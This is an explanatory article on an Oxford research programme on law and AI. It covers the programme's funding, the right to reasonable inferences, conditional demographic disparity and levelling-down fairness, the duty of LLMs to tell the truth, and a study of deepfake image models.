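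Some of the group's other work is also evidence against the idea that the company controlled the group. In 2018, while DeepMind was paying for research on explainable algorithms, Wachter won her fellowship with a proposal in which she said the field had reached a deadlock. In 2021 Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued for stricter consumer protection where a few companies dominate online advertising, and the Oxford Internet Institute named Google and Facebook when it publicised the paper. Google is unlikely to have wanted that conclusion. But DeepMind's project had ended two years earlier, so the paper is weak evidence of how the researchers behaved while the company was funding them.

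A company can also influence a field by choosing which questions to pay for. The researchers on DeepMind's project expected opaque models to spread and asked how best to explain them and hold them to account. Their listed questions did not include whether some decisions should be off limits to such models. A company that builds these models might have been less keen to fund that question. Counterfactual explanations also suit companies. The University of Oxford promotes them as a way to explain decisions "without compromising commercial interests".

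But the researchers had settled on counterfactuals before the grant, so DeepMind may have backed them because it already liked their approach. Such funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because it helps one line of research grow faster than others.

Google released its What-If Tool eight months into DeepMind's project, when both companies belonged to Alphabet. In its case study, the university cites the tool as evidence of impact and separately lists DeepMind as a funder, but doesn't mention the connection. The tool drew on a paper that predated the grant, so Google's use of the method is still some evidence that it is useful, though Google was not a disinterested party.

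The grant agreement would show whether DeepMind could approve the research questions, comment on drafts or delay publication. It would not show which projects the researchers decided against because they expected a funder to dislike them.

The Initiative's organisers saw their fund partly as a counterweight to industry. Etulain and colleagues report worries that universities could not match the computing power of large companies. They also describe how, in 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies. Access Now said it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes.

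Philanthropic money is hard to separate entirely from company money here, because much of the donors' wealth comes from the technology industry. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, and Omidyar's organisations and Hoffman together supplied about three-quarters of the Initiative's money. Luminate also gave a grant to the Partnership on AI. Donors like these still have less to gain or lose from a particular rule about automated decisions than a company that sells AI does.

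### Money for the coordinators' other posts

The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, supports AI research across the OII. Faculty members and doctoral students can receive its money, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Dr Chris Russell*. The institute's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation Project Awards announced* (2024) reports that five faculty members got funding for 12-month projects in April 2024. Russell's post, which carries the foundation's name, overlapped with the last 16 months of GET's official dates. The foundation may have helped GET indirectly by supporting Russell, one of the programme's coordinators, but this was not a grant to the programme.

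Wachter's Humboldt Professorship is less closely connected to GET. Her post in Potsdam began three months after GET's official end date. The Humboldt Foundation's standard award for researchers in theoretical subjects is €3.5 million over five years, several times the total of GET's confirmed grants.

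## How the research moved from data protection to generative AI

GET's research moved from personal data to biased decisions, and then to chatbots and image generators, but its method changed much less. The researchers usually look for a harm that existing law does not cover, then propose a duty for companies or a test for courts and developers. They took this approach to explanations in 2017, and then to what companies infer about people.

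### The right to reasonable inferences

Companies infer a lot about people that those people never told them. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, pointed out that lenders had used Facebook data to decide who was eligible for a loan, and that Microsoft could predict Parkinson's disease from how people used a search engine. In the full paper, published in 2019 under the same title, they called such inferences "economy class" personal data.

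The GDPR lets people see, correct and delete their personal data, and object to its use. These rights are weaker for inferences, partly because regulators and courts must weigh them against a company's trade secrets and other interests. The CJEU had also treated data protection law mainly as a check on what goes into a decision. In 2014 the court ruled that applicants for Dutch residence permits had no right to see the legal analysis in their files, because the analysis was not personal data. In 2017 it ruled that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that the candidate could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers.

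Companies can also build a profile from anonymous data or from other people's data. The GDPR gives a person little say over that data, even when a company later applies the profile to them. Sometimes a company needn't identify anyone. Wachter and Mittelstadt borrowed the example of a shopping trolley that recommends products based on its contents and how fast the customer pushes it.

They proposed that before a company used "high-risk" inferences at scale, it should have to explain:

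1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

An inference would count as high-risk if it invaded privacy or damaged someone's reputation, or if it was hard to verify and the company used it for an important decision. The right was mainly meant for inferences that are hard to verify, such as "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years", rather than ones that are easy to check, such as "Jessie is a homeowner". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it would apply even when a human made the final decision. A German law on credit scoring, since replaced, was a partial precedent. It required scientifically sound methods and barred lenders from relying on a person's address alone.

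People could also challenge an inference afterwards, but the company would not have to revise it. Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted companies to remain free to make their own judgments, so a rejected borrower might only be better informed when arguing with the lender. It is also unclear who would decide what is reasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt rule out leaving that to companies alone, but do little more than suggest that outside reviewers might take part in the impact assessments the GDPR already requires.

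The EU has not adopted the right. The CJEU has since strengthened the protection of inferences in two rulings, though neither requires companies to justify their inferences in advance. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that the GDPR's stricter rules on sensitive data also cover information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

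### Why fairness resists automation

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turned from privacy to discrimination. Software that detects unfair decisions needs a fixed definition of unfairness and a threshold, and EU law supplies neither. Judges decide case by case who was disadvantaged, whom to compare them with, how large a gap must be and whether the employer or lender had a good reason for it. In a hiring dispute, the relevant group might be everyone who saw the advertisement, everyone who applied or only the qualified applicants, and the choice can change the result.

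Wachter and colleagues called this "contextual equality" and defended it because it lets courts take account of local history and politics. A developer who wrote a threshold into code would take that decision away from the courts. Other scholars also doubt that fairness measures can replace legal judgment. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares these measures with the CJEU's reasoning and finds that both often rest on unstated value judgments.

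But the courts' approach relies heavily on intuition, and people often cannot sense that an algorithm has discriminated against them. An applicant may notice a hostile interviewer but never learn that a program ranked other people higher. Wachter and colleagues concluded that courts had used statistics inconsistently and would need them more than before.

Courts had sometimes looked for demographic disparity, where a protected group makes up a larger share of the people who lose out from a decision than of those who benefit. At other times they had looked for what the paper calls negative dominance, where the group makes up more than half of those who lose out and less than half of those who benefit. Negative dominance did little harm as a test in early sex discrimination cases, since women were about half the population, but it protects minorities poorly. If a company with 100 white and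 10 black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 black employees and 10 white employees, black employees are not a majority of those harmed, and the company passes the test. To avoid demographic disparity, it would have to harm all 100 white employees. The paper urged courts to drop negative dominance.

### Conditional demographic disparity

They recommended a refinement, CDD, which makes the same comparison among similar people. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a page in the documentation of Amazon's cloud business, defines it as a weighted average:

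$$\text{CDD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i\,(D_i - A_i)$$

The analyst divides $n$ people into subgroups, for example by the department they applied to. Subgroup $i$ contains $n_i$ people. Within that subgroup, $D_i$ is the protected group's share of the people rejected, and $A_i$ is the protected group's share of the people accepted.

Take a university with two departments, each with 100 applicants:

| | Men accepted | Men rejected | Women accepted | Women rejected | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of rejected |
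|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Department B | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 80% | 80% |
| Whole university | 52 | 48 | 28 | 72 | 35% | 60% |

Across the university, women make up 60% of rejected applicants and 35% of accepted applicants, a gap of 25 points. Department A accepts 60% of both sexes and department B accepts 20% of both, so the gap within each department is zero and the conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0. Women do worse overall because most of them applied to B.

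Something similar happened in admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. In data from six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of accepted applicants. After weighting each department by its number of applicants, Wachter and colleagues reported that women made up 40% of those rejected and 42% of those accepted. This gives a conditional demographic disparity (CDD) of −2 percentage points, slightly in women's favour.

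A CDD of zero does not show that a system is fair. The university in the example might have too few places in department B because it has long neglected the subjects women choose, and comparing applicants only within departments would hide that. *Fair Enough?* (2023) argues that conditional measures are appropriate only if the factor held constant is legitimate. According to *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), the mathematics cannot justify the choice of factor, and the factors can reflect past unfairness. A company that chooses its own factors can therefore strongly influence its own result.

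Wachter and colleagues left that choice to the courts and warned that CDD "cannot assess whether illegal disparity has occurred". They wanted CDD to give judges, regulators and claimants a common set of figures. Because CDD is an average, a department that favours men can cancel out one that favours women, so it makes sense to look at the separate figures too. But checking every possible subgroup will turn up some gaps that are due to chance.

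Outside researchers have begun to test the idea. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained classifiers under fairness constraints to see whether this could reduce bias while leaving judges room to interpret the law. They described their results as preliminary.

### Amazon's use of CDD

Amazon released SageMaker Clarify, which includes CDD, in December 2020. The 2020 paper on CDD credits Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders with proposing the measure under another name, and notes that statisticians had used the underlying idea for more than 45 years. Wachter and colleagues connected the measure to EU law and argued for reporting the size of a gap instead of a pass or fail. In its REF case study, however, the University of Oxford says that the paper "coined" the concept, and the Oxford Internet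 Institute's *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software* (2021) calls CDD a new method.

Amazon has since stopped developing Clarify. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, the tool closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. AWS now advises developers to calculate bias measures themselves from the published formulas. CDD is fairly easy to calculate this way, but fewer developers will come across it as a ready-made option. There was never a way to tell from CDD's inclusion in Clarify how many developers used it.

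The Oxford Internet Institute also says that CDD influenced the EU's AI Act, but gives no evidence on its programme page. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, without prescribing CDD or any other fairness measure.

### Levelling down and OxonFair

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2024) that many methods for closing gaps between groups make some groups worse off without helping anyone. For example, if a cancer-screening program finds 90% of tumours in one group of patients and 70% in another, a developer could equalise the rates by making the program miss more tumours in the first group. More patients would die, and nobody in the second group would be better off.

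Philosophers call this "levelling down" and have long used it as an objection to strict equality. Russell and others had found it in image-recognition systems in 2022. The 2024 paper traced the problem to a habit of defining fairness as the absence of a gap between groups. It proposed "levelling up" instead, where developers would set a minimum standard for every group, such as requiring the program to find at least 85% of tumours in each.

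Levelling up has drawbacks too. A program that flags more scans as suspicious will usually find more tumours but also cause more false alarms, so patients in the worse-served group may undergo more unnecessary biopsies. Someone also has to choose the minimum. The researchers wanted developers to make these trade-offs openly, by considering the harm each kind of error does.

OxonFair, released in 2024 by Eoin Delaney, Russell, Wachter, Mittelstadt and a further co-author, puts this into practice. It is free software for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, including systems that work with text or images. A developer chooses a measure of performance and a fairness requirement, such as a minimum detection rate for each group. The software adjusts the cut-off scores for different groups to get the best performance that meets the requirement. It uses data held out from training, because a model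 can look fair on its training data and still treat new people unfairly.

Separate cut-offs create a legal problem. A hospital may have good reason to read scans from different groups differently, but a bank that required a higher score from men than from women could be directly discriminating on grounds of sex. OxonFair can enforce many definitions of fairness, but the developer still has to find out which ones the law allows, which is consistent with the 2020 paper's argument.

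### Medical AI and the EU AI Act

The same question of who should make value judgments came up under the AI Act. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, which consist largely of industry experts. In a 2024 paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that these bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to decide what fairness requires. They proposed "ethical disclosure by default", under which standards would make companies test their systems and publish the results. As with CDD, the aim was to standardise the evidence and leave the judgment to others, in this case the people affected and their representatives, though disclosure helps only if someone has the time and power to act on it.

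Work on medical AI led the group towards language models. The EU's rules on medical devices depend heavily on the purpose that a manufacturer declares. Daria Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt examined how poorly this suits AI. A general-purpose chatbot is a clear example, because people ask it about their symptoms whether or not its maker intended it for medical use.

### Language models and the truth

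Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In a 2023 comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell warned scientists against treating LLMs as sources of knowledge. Designers train LLMs to give helpful and convincing answers, but these may be false, and people tend to trust a fluent answer as they would a knowledgeable person.

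They recommended using LLMs as "zero-shot translators". The user supplies reliable material and asks the model only to change its form, for instance to turn notes into prose or data into a chart. The user can then compare the output with the input. Models can still make mistakes when they rewrite a text, so someone has to check the output. Users who follow this rule also miss out on information the model could add, a drawback that has grown as models have become more capable. When a model cites documents, users can also check its output against them.

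In 2024 the three moved from advice for users to duties for companies with *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* They introduced the term "careless speech" for answers that sound confident and plausible but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. It differs from disinformation because nobody intends to deceive. Each mistake may be too small for anyone to sue over, but the three were concerned about the cumulative effect on science, education and public debate as people repeat such mistakes and come to rely on the same few systems.

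They looked for a general duty to tell the truth in EU human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and liability rules, but found only limited duties in particular sectors. To build a broader duty, they drew on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a German case in which a court held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Their proposal would require LLM providers to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

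The proposal works less well when the truth is disputed. A court can establish that a model invented a reference, but it is much less able to rule on a contested point of history or economics. A company facing liability might make its model evasive or have it repeat official positions. Public involvement is meant to stop companies or governments from deciding alone what is true, but a vote does not settle a factual question. The duty is easiest to defend for checkable errors, such as false citations.

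### Deepfake image models

Will Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell also studied what happens when people modify a model after a company releases it. In 2024 they found that small amounts of further training could make language models noticeably more toxic, even when the people training them didn't intend this. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined image generators that people had deliberately adapted to depict a particular real person.

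The researchers analysed the public descriptions and download figures of thousands of models on the websites Hugging Face and Civitai. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the models. Some depicted global celebrities, and others Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many descriptions signalled that the model was for making sexual images without the person's consent.

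Making one takes little skill or money. With low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, a person with a powerful home computer needs as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes.

The counts measure how available these models are, not how much harm they have done. One person can download many models, and a download does not show what images that person made. Descriptions can also mislead in either direction, but the problem would still be large unless such errors were enormous.

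Unlike the group's usual work, the study does not propose a new right or measure. The websites' terms already prohibited these models, and lawmakers were already acting against such images, so the main gap was in enforcement. Hawkins and colleagues provided evidence of how large that gap was and called for stronger action.

### Public subsidy and happiness

Generative AI remained the members' main public concern in 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How public opinion is turning against AI* lists press comments from that July in which Wachter discussed biased LLMs that could sway public opinion and Russell discussed American technology companies' influence over intimate medical decisions.

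Wachter's newest proposal is broader than any earlier one. According to the abstract the Institute for Ethics in AI published for Wachter's November seminar, EU policy tries to make AI less risky but does little to make it beneficial. Meanwhile, the public supports the industry through tax breaks, public funding, access to land and data, and looser laws on privacy, labour and the environment. The abstract calls the public a shareholder "in all but name" that gets little in return.

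Under the proposal, companies seeking a new or extended subsidy would have to predict measurable gains in public happiness, and governments would hold them to those predictions. The measures would come from psychological research on three things that contribute to happiness: relatedness (close ties with other people), competence and autonomy.

This gives governments leverage that they lack over a company that asks for nothing, but they would have serious difficulty telling how much a company had affected people's happiness. Happiness also depends on health, income and much else, so a company could claim credit for an improvement it did not cause or blame a failure on the economy. Controlled trials could help with a single product, such as a tutoring program, but would work poorly for a general-purpose model that millions of people already use. Some of the subsidies are also hard to withdraw,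 because a government can stop paying a grant but cannot easily restore a privacy law for one company that missed its target.

In their October 2026 comment, Mittelstadt and Wachter applied the same argument to AI companies' warnings that their own technology could threaten humanity's existence. They argued that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth. But if the warnings are right, no gain in happiness would make up for it, and governments would still need rules that address the danger directly.
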